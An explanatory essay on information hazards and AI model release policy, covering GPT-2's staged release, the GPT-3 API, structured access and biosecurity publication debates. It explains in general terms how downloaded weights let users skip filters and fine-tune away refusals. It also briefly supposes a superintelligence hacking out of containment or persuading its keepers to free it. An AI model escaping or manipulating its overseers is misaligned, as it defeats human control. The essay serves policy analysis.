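# Information hazards and the case for keeping powerful AI models behind APIs

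## How AI models are released and who ends up holding them

An information hazard, a term introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The idea supports the argument that if an AI model could help people do great harm, its developer should keep the model itself and offer it only as a controlled service. A developer that thinks its model is dangerous has to decide what to release and to whom. It can publish everything, publish nothing, or choose an option in between, and these options leave very different people holding the model.

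A trained language model is a large file of numbers called weights, or parameters, and their count is a measure of the model's size. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights. A developer that keeps the weights can still let people use the model through an API, an interface that carries users' requests to a model on the provider's computers. The dispute over releasing weights is mostly about frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time.

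### One request, two routes

Suppose that a model is able to write a program for breaking into a particular hospital's appointment system, and that someone wants that program.

If the model sits behind an API, the person first needs an account. The request goes to the provider's computers, where a filter may block it before it reaches the model. The developer has probably also trained the model to decline requests of this kind. A second filter can check the answer before the person receives it. The provider can also keep a log, so that staff who notice the attempt a week later can close the account and search for others like it. The training, filters, monitoring and account rules are the model's safeguards. They sometimes fail, and a cleverly worded request may still produce the program. But the provider gets several chances to catch it, and can repair a broken filter for all users at once.

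Once a person has downloaded a model's weights, their requests never leave their own machine. The developer's filters are separate programs, so the person doesn't have to run them. The model's training to decline requests is harder to remove because it is in the weights. Businesses adapt models to their own documents or customers through fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, and the same technique can erode a model's refusals. Nobody else sees the person make these changes or use the model. If the developer later regrets the release, it can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one.

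Someone who downloads a model may still lack the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's release from access to it. It estimates that running even a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, required at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 before the price of servers. Our imagined attacker probably doesn't own such a machine, but they could rent one from a cloud company. They could also choose a small model made by distillation (training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities). The paper mentions a distilled DeepSeek model that runs on a personal computer, with some loss of performance. Or they could use a copy of the large model hosted by another company. That company could monitor the attacker and refuse them service, but the original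 developer could not, and the attacker could look for a host with lax rules.

### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways of releasing a model into six levels, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. The table shows what a user gains and what the developer keeps at each level.

| Level | What a user can do | What the developer can still stop | Example |
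|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; outsiders may see selected results, or may not know that the model exists | All outside use | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Use whatever has come out so far, often a smaller version | The next stage, but not the use of weights already out | GPT-2 during 2019 |
| Hosted | Type inputs and read outputs on a website or in a chat program | Any request, any account, or the whole service | Midjourney |
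| API | Build software on the model, test it systematically, sometimes fine-tune it | The same, and it can also cap the rate of use | GPT-3 at its launch |
| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the model, and remove its filters | Very little, apart from suing over a broken licence | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, and also study the training data and retrace how the developer built the model | Very little, and it cannot choose who gets a copy | BLOOM, GPT-J |

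The step from API to download is much the largest between levels. Before it, the developer can change any user's access at any time, but releasing a model for download can't be undone. The middle levels roughly match what Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, calls structured access, in which people use a model under controls, without getting what they would need to copy or alter it.

Staged release doesn't quite fit in the list because it is a schedule whose stages can be hosted, downloadable or anything else. It also depends on the developer keeping control of what it has not yet released. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

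Developers can also restrict any of these forms to people they approve, which she calls gating. Gating works fairly well on a hosted model, since the developer can withdraw access. She considers it unreliable on a downloadable model, because researchers share files within their own circles and the developer cannot monitor this. Licences have a similar weakness. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion both came with conditions on use, but a developer can hardly enforce them when it cannot see how the model is used.

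Closed release is not obviously the more responsible choice. Outsiders can audit and study a model more thoroughly the more open it is, and only the developer's own staff can examine a fully closed one. Solaiman describes the central tension as between sharing power and containing harm, and she counts gated access among the arrangements that concentrate power, since the company still makes the critical decisions. She also found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end of the range, while the more powerful ones, especially from large companies, were mostly closed. Closed releases became more common after one release in 2019.

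### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then known for publishing its work freely, announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, but it could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would not release the weights, training code or dataset because it feared people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company instead released a smaller version with 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million).

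OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to allow more time for discussion.

There was no schedule for releasing the rest in February, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. The phrase "staged release" came in May, when, as MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI revised its stance. The stages were then as follows:

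- In May OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters, and began sharing the larger ones privately with partners in AI and security.
- In August it published one with 774 million. By then four universities and institutes were studying the full model under agreements with the company.
- On 5 November, a date that Synced (2019) confirms, it published the full model with its code and weights.

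Researchers at Cornell, one of OpenAI's partners, showed people news articles written with GPT-2, and 72% of one group judged them credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had selected the better samples, as a propagandist would. In a later survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

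OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of GPT-2. It had seen some talk of using the model for spam and phishing but no code, instructions or cases, and it added that it could not be aware of every threat. OpenAI had not yet published the full model then, so the finding mostly concerns the smaller versions. It fits the view that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, but also that holding back the best version helped, or that misuse went on where OpenAI wasn't looking.

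### The dispute over GPT-2

The day after OpenAI announced that it would withhold GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated what it would cost someone else to reproduce the model. OpenAI's previous model had needed eight processors for a month, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, assumed eighty processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. He concluded that withholding the model would delay others by at least a couple of months, which he thought was useful for the same reason that software companies want time to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it. But a foreign government running a disinformation campaign could easily find $100,000, while the small groups who might build defences could not,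 so he thought withholding would shut out the wrong people. Howard wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang divided dangerous technologies into the destructive, such as engineered viruses, and the deceptive, such as doctored photographs. He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. His example was Photoshop, which turned out fairly harmless because people learned to doubt pictures. OpenAI had already announced what GPT-2 could do without releasing it, but Zhang argued that few people read research blogs and that tools and artworks built on open code reach far more of them.

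Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that text is different from pictures. Most of what people learn from one another comes through language, so if the public came to distrust all online text, the internet would lose much of its usefulness. His main worry was thousands of short, varied comments that create the appearance of public support, more than any single convincing fake. He granted that someone would probably put an equivalent model online within months, and that the governments and corporations with most to gain could build their own. He still thought the delay was useful, partly because it gave lawmakers some time and let the field practise on a low-stakes case.

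I think Zhang's concession is the important part of this exchange for later models. His argument applies to technologies that work by fooling people, but knowing that a virus exists does not protect anyone from it. He said outright that nobody should make sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies easily accessible. So someone can agree with him entirely about GPT-2 and still want to withhold a model that helps people make weapons.

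Howard's estimate about replication held up well. After the August release, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling trained their own version of the full model and published the weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing, which Google had provided, at about $50,000 and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most tests. They argued that releasing their model would help defenders, because so many others could replicate it and because such models were the best tool for detecting generated text.

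However, copying the recipe did not always work. *Addendum*, by another student, described a model that matched GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, yet no one had released a full-size model. Hugging Face and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had chosen staged releases of their own. The full model stayed out of circulation for about six months, partly because of cost and partly because other groups held back, until a single group with a different opinion released a version of it.

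The cost of training has since fallen sharply. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in January 2026 that the original model cost about $43,000 to train and that he could now train a higher-scoring one for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

OpenAI also picked the partners who saw the full model early. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board", so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

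### GPT-3 and the API

In June 2020 OpenAI took a different course with GPT-3, a much larger successor. It published no weights, even of a small version, and offered the model through an API to approved customers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few small businesses could have used the weights anyway. With an API, the company could respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to an open model that "turns out to have harmful applications".

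The controls were quite strict by later standards. Customers had to submit each application for review before launching it, and OpenAI asked how open-ended it was, who would use it and how its makers would deal with misuse. The company reserved the right to cut off uses such as harassment, spam and radicalisation. Customers could adapt the model by training it on their own examples, but only through OpenAI's service, and they never held the adapted model themselves.

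It is hard to say how much safety motivated the decision to use an API, because an API lets a company both stop spammers and charge customers. OpenAI was open about its commercial reason and listed it first.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in full after withholding it for nine months. With GPT-3, it spoke of broadening access over time, but this meant admitting more users to the API, not releasing the model, so OpenAI still decided who could use it. By September 2020 the API had drawn tens of thousands of applications. A separate programme for academic researchers had also drawn tens of thousands of applicants; OpenAI had started with a very limited number of them and was favouring those who worked on fairness and representation. That month OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Outsiders who wanted to study a model of this size independently of OpenAI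 had to wait for someone else to build one. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, did so with OPT-175B, which Tech Policy Press described as an open alternative to GPT-3.

In 2026 developers went back to withholding models from the general public on grounds of danger, beginning with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

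## What Bostrom means by an information hazard

Governments and scientists withheld true information from the public long before anyone withheld a language model. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, recall that the United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all information on nuclear weapons until officials formally declassified it. Bostrom wanted a vocabulary for cases like this and for many milder ones, and in *Information Hazards* (2011) he describes some thirty ways in which true information can do harm. His examples range from the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon to his grandfather's hints, which gave away football results before his father could watch the match. The definition goes back at least to a draft by Bostrom (2009), which opens with a line from Ecclesiastes, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow".

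### What the definition includes

Bostrom defines an information hazard as the risk of harm that information creates, not as the information itself. People do call a virus's genome an information hazard, which is acceptable shorthand, but the size of the risk depends on who gets the genome and what else they have.

The definition covers possible spread as well as actual spread. A laboratory notebook can create a hazard before any outsider reads it, because someone might steal it or its owner might publish it.

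Information can also be hazardous without ever causing harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a guide to the concept, gives the example of a paper on a technology that looks dangerous. Writing the paper can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. But there must be a specific reason to expect harm. When someone merely thinks a risk is worth bearing in mind, the group suggests the phrase "potential information hazard", and it advises against applying the label to all biological research.

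Some information harms the person who learns it. Bostrom imagines a dying mother whose son has just died in a distant war. She will spend her last days in despair if the letter telling her arrives quickly, but die in peace if it is late. Other information doesn't harm the person who learns it but helps them harm someone else, as when a burglar finds out where a family keeps their money and when they will be home. Some people use "information hazard" only for knowledge that hurts the knower, which Convergence Analysis calls a misunderstanding. The cases that worry people most, including nearly everything in the dispute over AI models, involve information that enables harm to others.

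Whether information counts as a hazard also depends on whose harm is considered. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the information may well harm him. Bostrom does not count this as a risk overall, since it is sometimes right to harm people, but he allows that it is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view.

Bostrom leaves out harm from false information because he thinks many of the ways it works are obvious, as when someone wrongly tells patients that a carcinogenic drug is safe. He doesn't deny that such harm is serious. He also leaves out harm done by commands. A dictator who proclaims "Invade that country!" spreads information, but people die because his army obeys the order.

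### How the information spreads

One of Bostrom's two classifications sorts hazards by what passes from one person to another. He calls these modes of information transfer.

| Mode | How the risk arises | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Someone gets specific details | The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon |
| Idea | Someone gets a general idea and can work out the details | Using nuclear fission to make a bomb |
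| Attention | Someone notices which of many known possibilities is worth pursuing | Public debate about defence against viral attacks, which suggests to an enemy that viruses make promising weapons |
| Template | Someone imitates a person or an organisation | A bad role model, or a way of running a firm that a competitor copies |
| Signaling | An act reveals something about whoever does it | Serious academics avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of seeming flaky themselves |
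| Evocation | The manner of telling sets off a harmful state of mind | A vivid account of an event that would have had no such effect in dry prose |

Data leave less work to the recipient than ideas do. A blueprint saves an engineer most of the design work, while the bare idea of a fission bomb is useful only to someone who is already well prepared.

Attention hazards are easier to miss because they can arise from facts that anyone could look up. An attacker has countless ways of doing harm to search through, and public discussion can spare them much of the search by drawing attention to an effective one. Bostrom points out that the better defenders get at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an attacker. A developer creates the same problem by announcing which kind of attack its new model is best at.

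The other modes are less relevant to releasing AI models, although signaling can do damage on a large scale. If the best researchers avoid an important subject to protect their reputations, society goes without their work on it.

### Kinds of harm that bear on AI

Bostrom's other classification sorts hazards by their effects. Many entries, such as embarrassing facts or an advertising jingle stuck in someone's head, have little to do with AI, but a few are useful for thinking about how to release a model.

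An **enemy hazard** exists when information would make an enemy stronger and so more of a threat. Armies use camouflage and counter-intelligence to reduce it. A country can also create the hazard itself, by doing research that its enemies later obtain. Bostrom suggests that the United States might hold back from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, because it relies so heavily on electronics that its adversaries would gain more from their existence. (He also considers how fast a military lead leaks away.)

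A **competitiveness hazard** is the risk that a rival will gain an advantage by learning something, even if the rival means no harm. For example, a job applicant may lose to someone who knows more. One variety is the intellectual property hazard, the risk that another firm will obtain a company's methods or designs. A company that keeps its model secret may therefore be guarding against strangers who would misuse it, rivals who would sell it, or both. Bostrom's term "information hazard" covers the company's lost profits as well as the public's safety, so a company that uses the term has not yet explained whose loss it means. OpenAI, by contrast, gave its commercial and safety reasons for the GPT-3 API separately.

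In an **information asymmetry hazard**, harm arises because one party knows something the others don't. Bostrom's main example is the used car market, where sellers know whether their car is bad and buyers don't. Buyers offer low prices because they fear getting a bad car, so owners of good cars refuse to sell, and mostly bad cars are left on the market. The remedy here may be to share the information more widely. If only the developer knows what its model can do, its customers and regulators are in roughly the same position as the car buyers.

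An **information infrastructure misuse hazard** is the risk that a system will work as its makers intended and still be used for harm. Bostrom's example is a government database of information about citizens. The government that builds it may be trustworthy, but later governments will inherit it. He has the same worry about firms such as Google, and asks how useful a twenty-first-century Stalin would have found the emails and search queries his enemies wrote before he came to power. The logs that an API provider checks for misuse are a similar collection.

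An **artificial intelligence hazard** is a danger that comes mainly from a program's cognitive ability rather than from any machinery it controls at the start. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that can only exchange text with its human keepers, but might hack its way out or persuade them to release it. His table of types lists this hazard under information system hazards, but his text removes it from that category. Information system hazards arise when inputs or interactions make a system behave badly, as when a computer virus infects an AI's operating system, and they normally exclude dangers from an AI's own cognition. He grants that an AI is in some sense an information system, but so is a human brain, and he thinks the risks from intelligence in general are too varied to usefully group together.

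AI can also count as a **development hazard**, in which progress in some field gives people new capabilities with bad consequences. Bostrom recalls physicists who had entered their profession for the joy of discovery and found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He calls a technology a development hazard if it would be easy for all sorts of people to abuse or would probably cause a severe accident, and an enemy hazard if it would strengthen one particular rival, though he admits that the line is vague and some technologies fall on both sides of it. He says even medical advances that save infants carry a development hazard if they contribute to overpopulation, though this doesn't make them bad on balance.

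OpenAI's stated reasons for controlling GPT-2 and GPT-3 were about people misusing the models. In Bostrom's scheme, these concerns fall under enemy and development hazards, not artificial intelligence hazards.

### Misinformation, trade secrets and dual-use research

Misinformation is false or misleading, so it falls outside the definition. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction between two risks of language models, which may confidently make things up or may give accurate help that someone uses to do harm. Many of OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were about deceptive text, which would mostly have been untrue. The knowledge of how to build such a model was a better candidate for an information hazard, because it was true and would have helped people to deceive others.

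A trade secret is information that a firm keeps to itself for its own advantage. A leak to a rival harms the firm, and so is an information hazard for it, but can benefit nearly everyone else, including customers, who may get lower prices. Bostrom includes trade secrets among the generally accepted exceptions to society's preference for knowledge. He also thinks that easy theft could undermine whole industries, because firms would find it harder to profit from their own research. But where the law protects intellectual property too strongly, he writes, developments that made copying easier could benefit society.

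Dual-use research is work that people could use for good or harm. Biology regulators have a narrower category, dual-use research of concern. Smith and Sandbrink report that the US National Institutes of Health define it as life sciences research that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health and safety. The category covers only research projects in one field, whereas an information hazard can arise in any field, and from an overheard conversation as well as from a study. The category also needs a boundary that officials can enforce. In 2022 the American rules applied only to federally funded institutions and only to work on 15 agents and toxins. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) accept the need for clear lines but note that one can easily imagine work outside them that would produce dangerous information.

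### A public genome, a possible bomb and a banned book

Bostrom argues that discussing the genome of a deadly virus can add to the risk even if the genome is already on the internet, because discussion can make it more prominent. The risk can also grow without any discussion. The genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus are public, and they become more dangerous as more people gain the means to make viruses from written sequences.

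Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, gives the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, as an example of the attention problem. Researchers had assembled the virus from DNA fragments they bought commercially. Specialists already knew this was possible, since others had assembled much larger genomes, but few other people would have connected synthetic yeast chromosomes with dangerous viruses. News articles about horsepox then explained the connection to the public. Esvelt thinks even a citation adds a little to the hazard, so he deliberately left out the references when he mentioned public sources of dangerous detail in his own article.

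Lewis and colleagues propose a test that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They say highly hazardous information should add significantly to people's capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. Most remarks about a public genome would add little. But they also ask who is likely to misuse the information. If the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, they probably know it already, so defenders may as well share what they know. If they are many and unsophisticated, even a fact that an expert could easily rediscover may give them a step they could not have managed alone. Esvelt's concern about publicity is strongest in this second case.

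Bostrom counts even the bare news that a nuclear bomb is possible as an idea hazard. The news contains no design, but it makes others more likely to try to build a bomb and to succeed. A government that hears it no longer has to worry about spending years on something impossible. The news is much less useful to a lone terrorist because, as Lewis and colleagues observe, only a state or something like one could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge. OpenAI had a similar effect on a much smaller scale when it announced GPT-2 and showed everyone what such a model could do. Offering a model through an API also reveals to every customer what it can do.

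Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom describes as rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may likewise infer that it is valuable and look harder. Public warnings can also inspire an enemy, and Lewis and colleagues give two cases. Japan learned from the Geneva protocols' repudiation of biological weapons that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Bostrom's complaint is about clumsy suppression. Neither case proves that secrecy is hopeless, because successfully kept secrets do not become famous examples.

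### What Bostrom concludes

Calling information a hazard, in Bostrom's sense, means claiming that its spread carries a risk of harm. This leaves open how large the risk is and what benefits come with it, so his definition does not support the common use of the term as a reason to keep quiet. Bostrom does not try to settle how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, and he leaves the policy implications to other work. The EA Forum's *Information hazard*, a reference page for people interested in effective altruism, also treats suppression as a separate question. The answer depends partly on moral views, such as whether knowledge is good in itself, and partly on what suppression would achieve.

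Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. The benefits of information may be so large that, even with the hazards fully counted, people invest too little in finding and spreading it. Ignorance also has dangers, which are often greater. People can sometimes tolerate a risk or insure against it. When action is needed, a society has options besides a ban, such as spending less on discovering certain things, much as someone who hates spoilers can avoid reviews.

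Sometimes partial knowledge is dangerous, and the best response may be to provide more information. A policy can also prevent the harm without restricting the information. In Bostrom's example, if people buying health insurance could learn their genetic risks and insurers could not, those at high risk would buy more cover, premiums would rise, and healthier people would drop out. Publicly funded health care for everyone would avoid this problem.

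Bostrom ends with two general attitudes and does not choose between them. Under the cautious one, society would give up its unquestioning commitment to pursuing truth and consider which areas of knowledge to promote, leave alone or perhaps impede. Researchers tend to favour their own field, so outsiders would take part in these decisions, possibly through democratic processes. The other attitude is a continued commitment to free inquiry. Its supporters can admit that true information is often harmful, because they only need to claim that people are better off on balance without attempts to control it. Bostrom also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

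Bostrom then suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for the second attitude, refusing ever to restrict information, is itself an information hazard. One of his types is the norm hazard, the risk that information will upset the expectations on which a useful norm depends. For instance, honest people do well in a society with little corruption, but if they come to expect widespread bribery, honesty starts to look foolish. Norms of seeking and telling the truth may be fragile in the same way, and making convenient exceptions could weaken them.

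### How biologists made the concept practical

A journal editor with a worrying manuscript needs more guidance than this. Lewis and colleagues tried to provide some for biology, and they began by rejecting the usual picture of a single scale from openness to secrecy. Either can backfire, and how much to disclose depends on who might use the information as well as on what it contains.

Their clearest case against automatic secrecy began in 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They arranged with the journal to publish without the genetic sequence, so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. The secrecy also meant that few groups could work on a treatment, and made it harder to find out how dangerous the toxin was. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium and tested it, their results contradicted the original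 report on both how different the sequence was and whether the antitoxins worked.

The mousepox case of 2001 was more difficult. Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations added a gene to the mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed mice that had been vaccinated against the ordinary one. Smallpox is a related virus, so readers feared that someone could alter it in the same way to defeat the smallpox vaccine. The Australian government favoured publication, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar virus without realising the danger. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines were not enough and that the world needed drugs as well. Critics saw only a danger to society. Lewis and colleagues judge that publication needed a stronger justification here than with the toxin, because they considered the toxin a possible terror weapon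 that would be hard to use for mass killing, whereas a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation.

In 2011 two laboratories showed that H5N1 bird flu, which is often fatal in people but rarely passes between them, could become transmissible among mammals. An advisory board to the US government recommended against publishing the papers. Opponents feared that someone would use the sequences to make a damaging strain. Supporters wanted people monitoring the virus in birds to know which mutations to look for. Lewis and colleagues describe this as a dilemma in which one of the "bad actors" is nature, because withholding the findings makes a natural pandemic harder to anticipate.

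They draw three recommendations from these cases. Scientists should try to predict before an experiment whether it will produce hazardous information, compare how much that information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. They add some rules of thumb for judging the hazard:

- If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the hardest one to discover is the most hazardous. It may be a practical technique and not an experimental result.
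- Information is more dangerous when it can replace something that bad actors lack, such as money or equipment.
- A judgement should take account of where technology is heading, since a method may soon become much cheaper.
- Uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard can cost more than overestimating it.

The botulinum case raises a doubt about the last rule, because caution there delayed the discovery that there was less to worry about. Lewis and colleagues partly answer this by adding that information that clarifies how large a hazard is is very valuable. On that view, a cautious laboratory could share its material early with a few others who can check the result.

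Much of the later work in biosecurity looks for similar arrangements between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish note that a scientist can get nearly all the benefit of sharing some ideas by telling one key researcher. Esvelt wants experts to review certain experiments confidentially before they begin. He also wants companies to screen all orders for synthetic DNA, which would make public genomes harder to misuse without removing them from the internet. Smith and Sandbrink recommend repositories that check who is asking for data, and APIs that let people use a dangerous dataset or program without holding a copy. They cite OpenAI's API for GPT-3 as a precedent. They also admit that such controls might hinder research without stopping misuse, and that judging applicants by their institution's record may be unfair to scientists in much of the world.

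Microsoft researchers later put a version of this into practice. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how they used AI tools to redesign proteins such as the poison ricin, entirely on computers, and found that the new versions got past the screening systems of companies that sell synthetic DNA. They worked in confidence with those companies and others for ten months and delayed publication until improved screening was in wide use. Their paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, but they held back the sensitive data and code in several tiers. To get them, scientists apply to the non-profit IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and purpose, and an expert committee reviews each request. The restrictions can be lifted once the risk subsides. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for managing an information hazard.

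*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling some data before it reaches the developers of biological AI models. It sorts data into five levels, the lowest of which contains the vast majority of biological data and would be unrestricted. The highest level covers data on viral variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains, in virus families that could cause a human pandemic. The controls would apply to newly created data, and governments would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

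Some early evidence suggests that such controls could work. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. Its predictions improved after some members of Bloomfield's team fine-tuned it on human viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if scientists controlled the data needed for this kind of retraining, releasing models openly would be less worrying. However, they base their levels on the assumption that a model's abilities closely follow the information in its training data. They acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will thrive from its sequence alone, and that the levels will need revision if models can generalise far enough from limited kinds of data.

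## Whether a trained model is information, a tool or both

The biologists' controls apply to things that someone can read before deciding whether to publish them, such as a toxin's sequence or a paper about a virus. Nobody can read a trained model this way, because its weights are billions of numbers and even its developer learns much of what it can do by trying it. So before calling a model an information hazard, it helps to ask what would spread and what a person would gain by getting it.

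### Four things that can spread

A developer can share parts of its work separately. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, lists the weights, permission to send prompts or fine-tune, knowledge of what the model can do, and details of its training. Someone with permission to send prompts receives answers, which may themselves be hazardous. The table matches each item with the closest of Bostrom's modes of information transfer.

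| What spreads | Closest mode | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| The weights file | Data | People learn almost nothing by reading it, and a computer has to run it |
| The model's answers | Data or idea; attention, if an answer picks out the best of many possible attacks | Nobody wrote the answers in advance, and some are false |
| Methods for building the model | Idea; data, if the recipe is complete | The fit is good, though following the recipe may cost a fortune |
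| News that the model can do something | Idea and attention | The fit is good |

OpenAI's work on GPT-3 shows how much the methods can matter. In 2020 the company published papers on GPT-3 and on "scaling laws", measurements of how a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reports that some of them thought these papers more dangerous than the model. Connor Leahy, one of the critics, recalled a saying that the only secret about the nuclear bomb was that it was possible. In his opinion, 99.9% of the damage from GPT-3 came at the moment of publication, because the paper showed everyone that making models larger worked. He was mainly worried about speeding up progress towards powerful AI, not about people misusing GPT-3. Several Chinese groups did later build similar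 models. OpenAI staff had taken the concern seriously enough to delay the papers, and the company later left the architecture, hardware and training method out of its report on GPT-4, for reasons of competition and safety that Wasil and colleagues quote.

The weights are harder to classify. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, and a list of numbers is neither true nor false. Shevlane remarks that the best description of a model is the model itself, meaning its code and all its parameter values, which suggests one way to count the weights as information. In that sense they are an accurate and complete description, as a genome is of a virus. But a blueprint is dangerous because an engineer can learn from it, while someone can use a model's weights for years without learning anything about how the model works.

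A model's answers also differ from a document because they don't exist until someone asks for them, as with the program our imagined attacker wants for breaking into the hospital's appointment system. A developer can therefore only sample the answers its model might give, whereas an editor can read all of a worrying manuscript. The model can also make up for skill the attacker lacks by explaining a difficult step again or suggesting why the last attempt failed. If it has access to other software, it may be able to run the attack as well. Bostrom's modes describe information passing from one person to another, but in this last case the attacker may receive only a message that the job is done.

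Bostrom's classification by effects handles this better. A model that helps a criminal creates an information infrastructure misuse hazard, like the government database that a worse government inherits. But Bostrom treats risks from a system's own "agency" separately, and he thought an AI would have to be very advanced before its ingenuity made it a serious threat. A model that carries out a criminal's instructions is somewhere between these two categories, because it chooses many of the steps toward the criminal's goal.

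### Shevlane's argument for structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share its weights like any other file. They can also run the model on a suitable computer to write the end of an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. He argues that discussions of responsible publication had treated models as information, and so had asked which pieces to publish. He prefers to ask how people should get access to the tool.

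Sharing only part of the information works well with facts. A sniffer dog can alert police to explosives in a bag without revealing what else is in it, and an analyst can learn how common a disease is without seeing anyone's medical records. But model weights and weapon designs are "how to" information, and the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. For these, Shevlane writes, "there exists no sweet spot" at which users know enough to use the technology only for beneficial purposes. They either know too little to use it at all or enough to use it however they like.

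In 2018 Chinese researchers published a paper on recognising Uyghur faces, and journalists have reported that the Chinese state uses similar facial recognition systems to watch the Uyghur minority. Researchers who want a model to work equally well for everyone would include Uyghur faces in its training data, which would also make it more useful for surveilling Uyghurs. Shevlane does not see how anyone could build the distinction between these uses into the model itself.

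Shevlane's main example of a failed compromise is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) describe training it on 147 million Reddit exchanges, using the design of GPT-2. They removed exchanges whose replies contained phrases from a long list of offensive ones, and left out many forums that were likely to contain more. The chatbot still produced occasional toxic replies, so they published the model and its training code but withheld the code for generating text. Shevlane points out that this blocked harmless and harmful uses alike, and that anyone who found substitute code online could use the model without restriction. He allows that people determined enough to find a substitute may be more responsible on average, but he considers this a very imprecise way of controlling use. Zhang and colleagues also ran an invitation-only demonstration site with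 controls on toxic output, which is much closer to what he recommends.

He puts the staged release of GPT-2 in the same class as DialoGPT. GPT-2's smaller versions were worse at writing fake news, as OpenAI had hoped, but they were also worse at everything else.

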